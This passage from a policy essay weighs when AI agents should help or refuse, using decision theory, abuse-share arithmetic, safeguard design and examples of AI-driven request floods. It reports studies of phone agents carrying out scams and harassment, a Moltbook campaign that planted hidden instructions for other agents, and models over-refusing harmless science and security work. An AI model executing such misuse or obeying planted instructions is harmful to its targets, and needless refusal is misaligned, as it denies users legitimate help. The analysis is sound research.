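In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), the economist Charles Manski sets out three standard rules for such choices. To maximise *expected value*, the designer puts probabilities on the possible shares and picks the policy with the best average result. If her average estimate is 0.5 per 1,000, helping gains 500 on average, so she helps. Under *maximin*, she picks the policy whose worst result is least bad, so she refuses. Under *minimax regret*, she picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest, so she helps. Unlike maximin, minimax regret also counts the good that a refusal would prevent. *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023), which applies minimax regret to medicine, recommends the rule partly because it lacks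 the "ultra-pessimism" of maximin.

Minimax regret has the odd consequence that a designer who can help a random fraction of requests and refuse the rest should do so. The best fraction to help is the largest regret from refusing divided by the sum of the largest regrets from refusing and from helping, here 1,000 / 1,500, or two-thirds. The largest regret then falls from 500 to 333. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that the rule always recommends some mixture when there are two options and either could be the better one.

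Random refusal would be a poor norm for an agent, though. Two people with the same cracked kettle would get different answers, and an abuser could ask again. If the agent helped with two-thirds probability each time, at least one of three attempts would succeed 96% of the time. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) considers planners who must treat everyone the same. Under minimax regret, they pick the option that would have received more than half of the mixture, so the agent in this example would help everyone. A company could still use the idea behind the mixture by releasing a feature to some accounts first and measuring the abuse before extending it.

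### Why the worst outcome is usually a bad guide

The economist John Harsanyi made the best-known attack on maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), a review of John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Harsanyi imagines a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Under maximin he could not take the flight, or even cross a street, because either could kill him, however unlikely that is. He would have to take the dull job, however much he preferred the one in Chicago.

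An agent under strict maximin would be just as useless. Someone could misuse directions to a school, a template for a complaint letter or advice on picking a lock. If the designer scores a refusal as zero and the worst possible sender would do any harm, the agent has to refuse everyone. But refusals have bad outcomes too, such as a parent never learning which cleaning products not to mix. Anthropic tells its models never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. Once the designer counts the bad outcomes of refusing, maximin may not favour refusal.

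A milder version uses the worst plausible *share* of abusers instead of the worst possible sender. If the designer is confident that fewer than 10% of kettle claims are false, helping is better even in the worst case, because the break-even share is 50%. This is closer to how economists use worst cases in robust mechanism design, which studies rules and incentives for situations the designer doesn't fully understand. *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* (Carroll, 2018) surveys the field.

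Brooks and Du (2025), in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, defend worst-case analysis as a way to find simple rules that keep working as circumstances change. That is an advantage for a norm that has to cover millions of users. They also give an example of how worst-case analysis can go wrong. One rule yields a payoff of 1 in every situation, and another yields 2 in every situation except one, where it yields nothing. A designer who looks only at the worst case picks the first, even if the exception is far-fetched. Brooks and Du therefore advise designers to examine the worst case a rule guards against, and to consider excluding it from the analysis if it is implausible.

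### When the worst case should decide

Maximin still has defenders, mainly for use under what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can put probabilities on the outcomes. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, sets out Rawls's three conditions for using it: the chooser can't assign reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the safe option provides, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the alternatives. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic.

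Help with making a virus more contagious meets these conditions fairly well. Nobody knows how many of the people asking are planning an attack, and the worst outcome is mass death. The second condition is harder to meet because vaccine researchers care about what they would lose, but it becomes easier if they can get the help another way, such as through a service that checks who they are. The household chemicals question fails the test because the worst outcome is much smaller and the safety information is useful to almost everyone who asks.

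People can misjudge whether the conditions hold. Gardiner considered genetically modified crops a good case for maximin, and the philosopher Jon Elster argued the same for nuclear power. Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date. He suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people lose by avoiding it. Suppose a technology could either bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cost $10 million. Maximin means banning it, which makes little sense if society can easily absorb the $10 million.

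Irreversible harm strengthens the case for caution because nobody can correct the policy after the first disaster. Heavy-tailed losses, where a few extreme events account for most of the total, also strengthen it. Suppose that out of 10,000 abusive requests, 9,999 do 10 units of harm each and one does 10 million. The average harm is about 1,010 units per request. A company that reviewed 1,000 of these requests at random would have roughly a 90% chance of missing the extreme one. If it did, it would estimate the average at 10 and set the break-even share at one in 11 instead of about one in 1,000.

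In such cases expected value is enough to justify a refusal, so the designer doesn't need maximin. With a realistic estimate of the extreme losses, even a tiny share of abusers exceeds the break-even point. Harsanyi argued more generally that where maximin gives sensible advice, it agrees with expected value or comes close. *The Harsanyi-Rawls debate*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends maximin partly on practical grounds, because identifying the worst outcome takes less information than estimating every probability. That helps with viruses, where the worst outcome is obvious, but less with moderate harms, because the designer has to know how common abuse is.

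### Measuring the share

Nobody knows *p* exactly, but the designer often needs to know only whether it is above or below the break-even point. Sunstein describes the same method in regulation. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, a regulator can adopt it without a more precise estimate. Similarly, a refund company doesn't need a precise fraud rate to conclude that fewer than half of its kettle claims are false.

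The method can't provide the same reassurance about the most dangerous requests. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in a million requests are abusive, a company would have to check about three million and find no abuse, using a check that almost never misses it. No realistic audit could show that help with the virus is safe, and that uncertainty is a reason to refuse.

The share of abusive requests can also change once the rule is known. Imagine a service that gets a million requests, 500 of them abusive, with *b* at 1 and *uh* at 999. Helping everyone produces a net gain of 500,000. If word then spreads that the agent will help, and another 1,000 abusive requests arrive, the same policy produces a net loss of 499,000. A designer therefore has to use the share she expects once the rule is known, which a survey of current users will tend to understate. Levels of harassment differ widely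 between chatbots, even in users' first messages, which suggests that abusive users do choose some chatbots over others. The loss would be smaller if the newcomers could have got the same help from another model, since *u* would then be lower for them.

Rules affect what people ask for as well as who asks. Guo and Shmaya (2023), in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, study an organisation in which one party proposes projects and another approves them. The proposer knows which projects are available and may hide the ones the approver would prefer. When the proposer can put forward only one project, the rule that minimises the approver's largest regret has two tiers. The approver always accepts a project that is good enough for her, and accepts a weaker one only some of the time, less often the more the proposer would gain from it. She loses something when she turns down a weak but acceptable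 project, but if she always said yes, the proposer would have no reason to offer anything better. For an agent, the results of a lenient rule likewise depend partly on the requests it encourages, which the past record doesn't show.

### Counting users and requests

The formula uses the share of *requests* that are abusive, which can be far higher than the share of users. Suppose 1,000 people use the refund agent. 999 of them file one honest claim each, and one files 300 false claims. The abuser is 0.1% of the users but files 23% of the claims. If he files 3,000, his share rises to 75%, which is above the break-even share of one half, so refusing all claims would do less harm than accepting them all. A cap of five claims per person is better than either policy, because it cuts his share to 0.5% without affecting the honest customers.

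For a harm that happens once, the number of dangerous people matters more than the number of messages they send. A terrorist who asks for the same instructions fifty times doesn't do fifty times the damage. Repeated requests still matter because they give him more chances to get past an imperfect refusal. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, fifty attempts give him a 64% chance of at least one success.

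### Who bears the harm

Adding up benefits and harms can also hide unfairness. The kettle owner gets the benefit while the shop bears the cost of fraud, and the people in Grok's pictures gained nothing from other users' harmless edits. A designer can give extra weight to harm to outsiders by multiplying *h* by *w*, which changes the break-even share to *b* / (*b* + *wuh*). If she counts the shop's losses ten times as heavily as the customers' gains, the break-even share for kettle claims falls from 50% to about 9%. An agent could still file ordinary claims if the fraud rate stayed below 9%.

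Defenders of maximin would give absolute priority to whoever fares worst. *The Harsanyi-Rawls debate* argues that people who take risks on others' behalf should be able to justify the decision to everyone affected, including the person who fares worst. Harsanyi objected that absolute priority leads to terrible choices. In one of his examples, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two pneumonia patients. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. The priority rule gives the drug to the cancer patient.

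A heavy but finite weight seems more reasonable for most agent norms than absolute priority. The right weight depends partly on whether anyone can fully compensate the victim. A refund service can compensate shops from its fees, which passes the cost of the fraud on to its users. No payment fully compensates someone whose sexualised picture has already spread, which justifies a much larger *w*.

### Between helping and refusing

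So far the choice has been between full help and refusal, but an agent can often do something in between. Suppose a partial answer keeps a fraction *s* of the benefit to honest users and a fraction *t* of the added harm. It beats refusal when

*p* < *sb* / (*sb* + *tuh*),

and it beats full help when

*p* > (1 − *s*)*b* / ((1 − *s*)*b* + (1 − *t*)*uh*).

If *b* is 1 and *uh* is 999, a partial answer that keeps 80% of the benefit but only 5% of the harm is the best choice when the abusive share is between about one in 4,700 and one in 63. At one in a thousand, where full help and refusal both come out at zero, the partial answer gains about 749 per 1,000 requests. If it instead reduces benefit and harm by the same proportion, either full help or refusal is always at least as good. A partial answer is therefore useful only if it leaves out more of what abusers need than of what honest people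 need.

*DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test for models that interpret images, applies this idea. The researchers asked models to describe pictures, some of which contained harmful material such as instructions for a dangerous activity. In what they call a *safe completion*, the model describes the harmless parts and addresses the risk, whereas a refusal "provides no utility". They left out requests to copy all the text in such a picture, because that task is itself harmful and the model should refuse.

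Offering an alternative can also be better than refusing outright. In a second version of Guo and Shmaya's model, the proposer can propose several projects, and the approver's largest regret falls because she has a better option than rejection. A refund agent could similarly offer a replacement part when it won't demand cash. But the model assumes that people can propose only projects that exist, so it doesn't cover customers who invent defects.

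Confirmation steps keep nearly all of the benefit, but every honest user has to complete them. Cormac Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people who ignore security advice are often rational, because the time needed to follow it is worth more than they lose to attacks. Lecture slides on the paper, TU Dresden's *Rational Rejection of Security Advice* (2010), give the figures for phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords. Estimated American losses of $60 million a year, spread over 180 million internet users, came to $0.33 each, or 2.6 minutes' work at the minimum wage. Any precaution that took a user more than 2.6 minutes a year would therefore use up time worth more than the phishing losses. Herley's abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Users Rationally Rejecting Security Advice* (2009), estimates that if users spent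 even a minute a day checking web addresses, their time would be worth about a hundred times all phishing losses.

The same test applies to the refund agent. Suppose 1% of kettle claims are false and a confirmation screen would prevent half of the harm they add. With *b* and *uh* both at 1, the screen saves 0.005 per claim. If the agent's help is worth half an hour to an honest customer, the screen is worthwhile only if it takes her less than about nine seconds. A question about what broke would probably meet that limit, but a request for a notarised statement would not. For requests that could do much more harm, a designer can justify far longer checks.

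Delay helps when someone uses the time to investigate. If the agent holds a claim for two days, the shop can compare the photo with earlier ones, and an honest customer loses little. Delaying instructions for a weapon achieves nothing unless someone checks the requester in the meantime, because nobody can take the information back afterwards. A company can also delay a whole feature while it collects evidence about abuse. Sunstein notes that waiting can turn an unknown probability into a known one, but people go without the benefits in the meantime. The missing information also makes it hard to judge whether the wait is worth it.

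Anthropic's constitution requires a model to be honest when it gives only partial help. The model may not imply that a deliberately weaker answer is the best it can do. It may keep its reasons to itself, but it must make clear that it is leaving something out. Honest users and abusers will then both know to look elsewhere for the rest. If an abuser can easily find it, *t* will be higher than the designer assumed.

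## What do uniform restrictions achieve, and what do they cost?

The easiest limit for a designer to set is one that applies to everyone. If a refund agent never invents a defect for any customer, the company doesn't need to check customers' identities or histories. Customers can file ordinary claims without sending in a passport, and the company has no passport copies that could be stolen.

A uniform refusal trained into the model also applies to anyone who buys or steals an account. If a company gives extra permissions to trusted accounts, whoever buys or steals one of them gets those permissions too. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that attackers built an AI agent that takes over other people's exposed AI models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

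A uniform rule treats people with the same problem alike, and they can learn the rule in advance. OpenAI makes a similar argument for its Model Spec, saying that specific rules reduce variation in answers to similar prompts and that publishing them helps people tell whether surprising behaviour is "a bug or a feature".

### The lawyer's version of the rule

Lawyers work under a comparable limit. Rule 1.2(d) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct forbids a lawyer to help a client do something the lawyer knows is criminal or fraudulent. It makes no exception for long-standing clients, rich clients or clients with spotless records. The rule is fairly narrow, since a lawyer may still explain the legal consequences of any plan the client proposes. A refund agent with the same rule could tell a customer what counts as fraud, but it wouldn't write up a defect he had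 admitted inventing.

The parallel with lawyers is limited because "know" in the Model Rules means actual knowledge. A lawyer can meet the client, read the files and ask questions for weeks, while the agent often has one message and a photo. If the agent declined only when it knew of a fraud, it would file nearly every false claim that came with a plausible story. Declining on suspicion goes further than the lawyer's rule and turns away some honest customers, and it causes most of the harm done by uniform restrictions.

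### How developers build limits into an agent

Developers usually begin with a written policy. According to *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, they then produce examples that follow the policy and use them to train either the model to refuse or a separate system to flag bad requests.

A request can therefore fail because a classifier stops it before or during the answer, the model writes a refusal, or an output filter blocks the finished text. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 test prompts, most of them harmless, to six models in August 2026. With Anthropic's Opus 5, the classifier stopped 794 prompts and the model refused 790, so counting only written refusals would miss about half of the prompts turned away. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol wrote 1,029 refusals, and policy blocks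 stopped only 146 prompts.

When a classifier blocks a request, a weaker model can continue the conversation. van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, describes a session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in which a classifier labelled his work as cybersecurity. Opus 5.5 stopped mid-answer, and the older, weaker Opus 4.8 took over. He saw a notice about the switch, and users can choose to have the conversation pause instead. This fallback is a kind of partial answer, which helps if attackers need the stronger model more than honest users do. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger one without typing anything suspicious.

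Anthropic blocks everyone from uses that are almost always malicious, such as developing ransomware. By default, it also blocks riskier dual-use work, such as exploiting a weakness during a security test. Verified users can apply for an exemption from the second block, so only the first is a fully uniform restriction.

### Banning topics or judging content

The crudest restriction bans a whole topic, such as hacking, which stops a company's own security staff as well as its attackers. The content-based framework, developed with cybersecurity practitioners, instead rates each request on five properties.

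| Property | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would carry out |
| Offensive risk | How likely and severe the harm would be, including how far it could spread and whether anyone could reverse it |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer would supply |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve someone's security |
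| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest people would ask for it |

Requests about a piece of software illustrate the first property. Looking for unused code contributes nothing to an attack, and looking for common security holes contributes a little. Writing a program that exploits those holes completes the main technical part of an attack, and also finding targets and attacking them completes nearly all of it. A topic ban would treat the last three requests alike.

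The framework also separates requests that older schemes for describing attacks group together. In two of its examples, a user asks how to make software start automatically, either when someone logs in to a Windows computer or when a Cisco network device starts. Three standard schemes classify these requests identically, but the framework's experts rated the Windows request as less risky, less complex and more common among legitimate users, because many ordinary programs start at login. A company could reasonably answer the Windows request and refuse the Cisco one.

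Each company chooses its own thresholds. The strictest example policy allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. If a company applied it to every message, it would block a request to convert a folder of pictures, because the experts rated the defensive benefit of that task as negligible. The policy makes sense only for requests that someone has already identified as security work.

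The experts ignored what users said about their intentions, because anyone can lie. They point out that three leading models, given two requests for identical actions, refused one and carried out the other because the introductions differed. Under a rule based only on a request's content, the user's admission in OpenAI's spherical-bomb example would make no difference.

However, the framework accounts for how often honest people make a request but not how often abusers do, and the break-even share depends on both. A request that honest users rarely make may still be safe to answer if attackers hardly ever make it. The paper suggests adding the frequency of abusive requests later. It also acknowledges that experts disagreed on some ratings, that companies would need to automate the rating, and that an attacker can split a job into pieces that each look harmless.

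### Good faith within fixed limits

OpenAI's Model Spec combines a trusting default with a few fixed limits. The trusting default dates from the first version, in 2024. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by thezvi, lists that version's defaults, beginning with "Assume best intentions from the user or developer".

In its March 2026 account of the Spec, OpenAI illustrates this principle with a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan. A reply that first asks the user to justify the business ethically violates the Spec. Tobacco harms smokers, but selling it is legal, and OpenAI doesn't want the model to judge lawful businesses.

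This good faith does not extend to the hard rules, which mostly forbid help that could contribute to catastrophe or direct physical harm, or that would break the law. When OpenAI announced a revised Spec in February 2025, it intended the "Stay in bounds" section to cover every reason its models should refuse. This gives users a way to challenge over-refusal, because turning down the kettle owner for a reason that isn't in the section is a fault in the model.

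Even these limits aren't completely uniform, because OpenAI adds safeguards for users under 18. They also describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, which may differ from what the models do. The Spec can be up to about three months ahead of the current models, and OpenAI admits that training can accidentally teach behaviour the Spec forbids.

This structure of good faith for low-harm requests and fixed limits for the most dangerous ones fits the break-even calculation fairly well. Getting a model to identify which kind of request it has received is harder.

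### What restrictions miss

*It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a phone by reading the screen, tapping and typing. The researchers took 144 misuse tasks from publicly reported violations of Chinese regulations and expanded them to 1,381 variants across 27 apps. The tasks included harassment, scams, fake reviews and buying regulated goods. All the instructions were in plain language, with no attempt to trick the model.

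In the simpler test, the researchers showed each model an instruction and the phone's home screen, and recorded whether it immediately refused. They also ran five agents on 50 of the tasks on a real phone. A person approved every action and blocked harmful final steps, such as sending an abusive comment.

| Model operating the phone | Refused at the first step | Refused during the phone test | Completed the task |
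|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.9% | 76% | 6% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 7.5% | 20% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4% | 14% | 86% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B (open) | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| AutoGLM-Phone (open) | 0% | 0% | 96% |

GPT-5.4's result shows that a developer can make a phone agent refuse most of these tasks. The other commercial models mainly reacted to instructions that sounded nasty. In the first-step test, Gemini refused 7.2% of the harassment tasks but only 1.4% of the frauds, probably because sending a scam message looks much like sending any other message.

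The researchers counted anything that broke the regulations as misuse, and about 12% of the original tasks involved content such as flaunting wealth or arguing against marriage, which is lawful speech in many countries. In tasks that involved mass commenting or reporting, an agent succeeded if it commented or reported twice, so the study shows agents starting such campaigns but not running them at scale.

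The models often recognised the harm when asked about it. Qwen3.5-Plus labelled 93.1% of the 144 original tasks as harmful, yet it refused only 2.2% of the variants when told to carry them out. Adding a safety reminder to the prompt raised refusals by 12 to 20 percentage points for two large models but had no effect on three small ones. (Köbis and colleagues also found a general reminder less effective than a specific ban.) Asking Seed-2.0-Pro to reconsider its output raised its refusals from 8.3% to 95.1%, but each task then took about 2.7 times as long.

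Sun and colleagues preferred a separate checker that reads the request before the agent acts. With GPT-5.4, the checker missed 3.5% of the misuse and flagged 9% of 144 harmless tasks. A small Qwen model missed no misuse and flagged 11% of the harmless tasks. Whether these error rates are acceptable depends on how common abuse is. If 100 out of 10,000 requests are abusive, the GPT-5.4 checker catches about 97 of them but also stops 891 harmless ones, so about nine in ten of the requests it stops are harmless.

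### What honest users lose

Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless questions that sound dangerous. Current models do well on the older test sets. The six models in Jordan's study refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, one of the older sets, but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, which is newer and harder.

These figures count only refusals that the model wrote, so they understate how often products with active classifiers block harmless prompts. Out of 5,914 harmless prompts, Opus 5 refused about 320 and its classifier blocked another 517, for a total of 14%. Ordinary users will see a far lower rate, because the test writers chose prompts that look suspicious.

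Jordan also submitted each refused harmless prompt four more times. Depending on the model, 2% to 15% of these prompts got a mix of answers and refusals, or 22% to 35% under looser scoring. So a uniform rule is less predictable in practice than as written, and a persistent abuser may get through on the second or third attempt.

Models seem especially prone to refusing harmless scientific questions. In *SciHazard* (2026), a test of scientific safety risks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 74.8% of the harmless questions but only 54.5% of the harmful ones, so its refusals were slight evidence that a question was harmless. GPT-5.4 had the best overall safety profile, but it refused 26% of the harmless questions.

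*Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (2026) includes a smaller example. Claude Opus 4.6 declined to classify whether a nerve agent has a smell, which designers of protective equipment need to know. The earlier Opus 4.5 answered, as did every other family of models in the test. Opus 4.6 answered a question about a second compound when it was written in chemical notation but refused when the researchers used its name, so the model was apparently reacting to the name more than to the substance of the question.

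People who defend computer systems have had the same problem for years. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined how three models responded to 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which students protect live systems from professional attackers. The models refused or watered down 12.2% of the requests. The rate was 30.5% for requests containing words such as "exploit" and 11.2% for the rest. The models dated from 2024, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

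Models refused 21.8% of requests from students who explained that they were authorised, compared with 11.6% of requests from everyone else. When the researchers removed the explanation from the first group's requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop may be chance, since models sometimes answer a request on a second attempt. Anyone can type such an explanation, which is some reason to distrust it. But a rule that ignores identity should give an unproven claim no weight in either direction, and these models seem to have refused more often because of the claim.

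van de Meer ran into similar blocks in 2026 while tracing a crash in PHP, a programming language, on his own kind of server software. Anthropic's notice acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes flag non-cybersecurity work". He still supports the restriction, and writes that he would have been more worried if it didn't exist.

The same rule can affect users very unequally. A shopper may never get a false refusal, while a toxicologist or a security engineer gets them regularly because their normal work vocabulary resembles an attacker's. Equal treatment is a good argument for uniform limits only when the limits are narrow enough that no honest group receives most of the false refusals.

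### Where refused abusers go

A company can apply a uniform rule only to its own users. *PowerBench* (2026) tested 24 models on requests that would shift power from one party to another and found average refusal rates that ranged from 1.3% to 35.2%. A user whose request the strictest model refuses can try a more permissive one, or download an open-weight model and run it privately.

Recent cyberattacks suggest that many attackers use open models or buy unauthorised access to commercial ones. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published in November by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reports that since September attackers have been pairing automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (cited in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Much of the software was originally meant for security testing.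 The NCSC had earlier predicted that most threat groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models.

The leading hacking program, Artex, works with whichever model its user connects. *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) links Artex to breaches at South Korean financial institutions and argues that the recent campaigns relied on mid-tier open-weight models. When attackers run such a model on their own machines, no company can close their account or update the model's refusals.

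Withdrawing an open tool does little to stop abuse. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that a security company discontinued its AI testing tool after attackers abused it, but independent copies remain available. By contrast, a company that runs its own model can tighten the rules for every user on the same day.

### Do restrictions then bind mainly the honest?

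Campbell and colleagues worry that uniform restrictions hinder defenders more than attackers. An attacker loses only a few hours by switching to a model without safeguards or training them away, while a defender usually has to use whatever model the employer has approved and so loses the help altogether.

But some attackers keep using commercial models. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, analyses prompt logs that Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected from attackers' own machines. The attackers were using ordinary commercial products, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, so the limits in those products do affect some of the people they are meant to stop. The trade in illegal access also suggests this, since few people would pay for a commercial model if a free one served them equally well. Buyers can get around bans on their own accounts, but they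 still face the model's trained refusals and classifiers.

Refusing abusers prevents less harm when they can switch to another model. Suppose the break-even share of abusers is one in 1,000 when no other model offers the same help. If 90% of the refused abusers would do the same damage with another model, the break-even share rises to about one in 100. That makes refusal considerably harder to justify, but stopping the remaining 10% can still be enough to justify it. Honest users can switch models too, which reduces the harm of refusing them. The case for a restriction is weakest where abusers can switch easily and honest users can't.

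Delay and added cost probably most deter casual abusers, such as the people in the die-roll experiments who cheated because the interface made it easy. If open models take months to match the best commercial ones, a restriction can still delay determined attackers, but this helps only if defenders use those months to fix their systems.

Some kinds of abuse are already easy to carry out without a commercial agent. GUI-Owl, one of the open phone agents that never refused, runs on a single consumer graphics card and took 58 seconds per misuse task, compared with 78 seconds for a person. Restrictions on commercial agents won't do much to stop a scammer who can set it up.

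In such cases, the target needs its own protection. The NCSC found that the recent attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness and were easy to detect, and that good security practice could have prevented nearly all of them. Similarly, a shop's own checks on refund claims work whichever agent filed the claim, even if its developer set no limits.

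## What if each request is acceptable and the harm lies in the volume?

Suppose a council's complaints office promises to read whatever residents send. The office is there to handle complaints such as one about a broken street light, but seventy a week from the same resident, each about a real defect, could keep staff from dealing with anyone else.

The council never needed to limit complaints because writing one took an evening. Many free services rely on this kind of effort, usually without having planned to. It keeps the number of requests down and gives a rough sign of how much the sender cares. An agent cuts the sender's work from an evening to a minute, but the official who has to go and look at the street light saves almost no time.

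### One office and 300 complaints

Suppose the office can decide 100 complaints a week, and 90 residents send one each. Everyone gets a decision within the week. Then three more residents tell their agents to report every defect they can find, and each agent sends 70 complaints a week, bringing the total to 300. If the office picks 100 at random, it decides about 30 of the 90 ordinary complaints, and three people out of 93 take up about 70% of its time. If it instead takes complaints in order, the backlog grows by 200 a week. After ten weeks, a new complaint is behind 2,000 others and waits 20 weeks.

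One more complaint delays nobody when there are 95 a week, but at 300 a week each extra complaint pushes another into a later week. The harm depends on the total, which an agent can't see from one user's request. The break-even formula doesn't help much either, because it starts from the share of requests that are abusive, which is zero here.

If agents instead led three times as many residents to complain, each about one real defect, the office would receive 270 complaints a week without any heavy users. A limit per person solves the problem of heavy users but not this one, which the council can solve only with more staff or fewer broken street lights.

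### Conference papers

Some of the best figures come from computer science conferences, where volunteers review every paper. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) has 1,665 papers on its public list for 2027, after receiving about 800 in each of the previous two years. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the pressure to AI tools that let people write papers on important open problems without understanding them. It also cites a rise from 20,000 to 60,000 submissions in one year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. An author who submits thirty correct papers breaks no rule of scholarship, but the committee can't seriously discuss them all.

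STOC's organisers responded with several rules, which they call experiments. No author may appear on more than five papers. Authors can no longer submit anonymously, and every submission is public, which should discourage people from sending unfinished drafts. Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which a visible human author explains it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI help with the slides but not an AI-generated talk. The organisers treat a paper without a video as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

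These rules already applied when the 1,665 papers arrived, and the total was still above the 1,200 to 1,600 the organisers thought likely. Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without them. But no author can account for more than five, so the increase of about 865 papers must come from at least 173 people. This looks more like the office with 270 separate complainants than the one with three obsessive ones.

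### Bug reports

The curl project maintains a free program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions. In April 2019 it began paying people who found security holes. *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, by curl's founder Daniel Stenberg, reports 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. Stenberg ended the payments on January 31, 2026, because AI-written reports of imaginary flaws were wearing out his team.

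The junk stopped, but the reports kept coming. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Most were now good. About 15% or 16% described a confirmed vulnerability, at least matching the rate before AI, and many others described ordinary bugs. Better models may have improved the reports as much as the end of the rewards did, since both changes came within a few months. But ending the rewards did not reduce the volume. By May, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure*, the team was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. He was spending nearly all his working days on them, and for the first time his wife told him she was worried about his hours.

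In the slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) estimates that each report takes hours to days to assess, and that higher-quality reports take longer. The curl team can't skip the minor ones either, because if it declines to list a real vulnerability in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, the reporter can appeal and someone else will list it.

In October, curl began requiring people to report low- and medium-severity problems publicly, where anyone can help assess them (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Only serious problems stay private. Over 90% of recent submissions were below the "high" level. Stenberg doesn't expect each report to take less work, but he expects more people to share it. He accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws.

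Other recipients have paused programs or turned submissions away, which also shuts out people with something new to report. Google paused its rewards for open-source bugs in October because staff couldn't keep up with automated reports, according to TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026). Knuth announced in *Moratorium* that he would not read reports of errors in his computer science textbooks that arrived after November 25, 2026, until he had posted updated lists of the known errors. His sampling suggested that the vast majority of recent reports repeated earlier ones. SocArXiv, where social scientists share papers, turned away most work about AI for around three months, partly to relieve its moderators, according to its director, Cohen (2026).

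### Tax appeals

American homeowners can appeal the official value of their house, which determines their property tax. In *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* (2026), Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues gave 645 households in Dallas County, Texas, a website with personal information, instructions and evidence for an appeal. A random half also got an AI chatbot, and 78% of them used it. Access to the chatbot raised the share who appealed without hiring anyone from 41.4% to 50.5%.

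If the same thing happened across a whole county, an office that had been receiving 41,400 such appeals would receive 50,500, or 22% more, even though no household would have filed more than once. The effect may be larger compared with no help at all, since the other half already had the website. On the other hand, these households had agreed to take part, so they may have been keener to appeal than most.

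It is hard to call the extra appeals abuse, because the effort of filing had been keeping people out, some more than others. *My Taxes are Too Darn High* (Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner, 2020) found in a field experiment that the trouble of filing plays a significant part in who protests. *Racial Inequality in Property Tax Appeals* (Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon, 2024) reports that minority homeowners appeal less often even though they bear a disproportionate share of the tax. *Fairness Drift* (2026) found that in Cook County, Illinois, appeals and the reductions they win rise steeply with home value. The Dallas chatbot may have widened such gaps, because it raised filing less among disadvantaged households.

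### Tickets, tables and a flood of posts

Ticket sellers faced automated bulk buying long before language models. The American BOTS Act of 2016 makes it illegal to get around the technical controls that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits. The Federal Trade Commission brought the first cases in 2021, accusing three New York brokers of using software and accounts in other people's names to buy tickets for resale. The brokers agreed to pay $3.7 million. The Act protects limits that sellers have set but doesn't ban bulk buying itself, so it does little for a seller that has no limit.

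New York State passed a law in 2024 that bars outside services from selling restaurant reservations without the restaurant's agreement. The law deals with resellers, but it doesn't cover a diner whose agent books tables at six restaurants for the same evening and cancels five an hour beforehand, leaving those five restaurants with empty tables.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows how easily a few accounts can flood a site that has no effective posting limit. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) collected 228,684 posts from about 39,500 accounts over 17 days. Two accounts, probably run by one person, made 7,179 of the posts (3.1%), all on January 31. One of them posted the same slogan 4,999 times in a single minute. A single copy would have been a nuisance at most. A second campaign from the same accounts also hid instructions meant to make other agents upvote and follow. The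 operator posted through the site's programming interface, so a simple script could have done this without any AI. In that case, limiting the volume would have required a limit set by the site rather than restraint by an agent.

### Caps, turns and lotteries

This table shows what different limits would do at the complaints office. Each of the three heavy filers still wants to send 70 complaints a week. In the last column, each has opened ten accounts.

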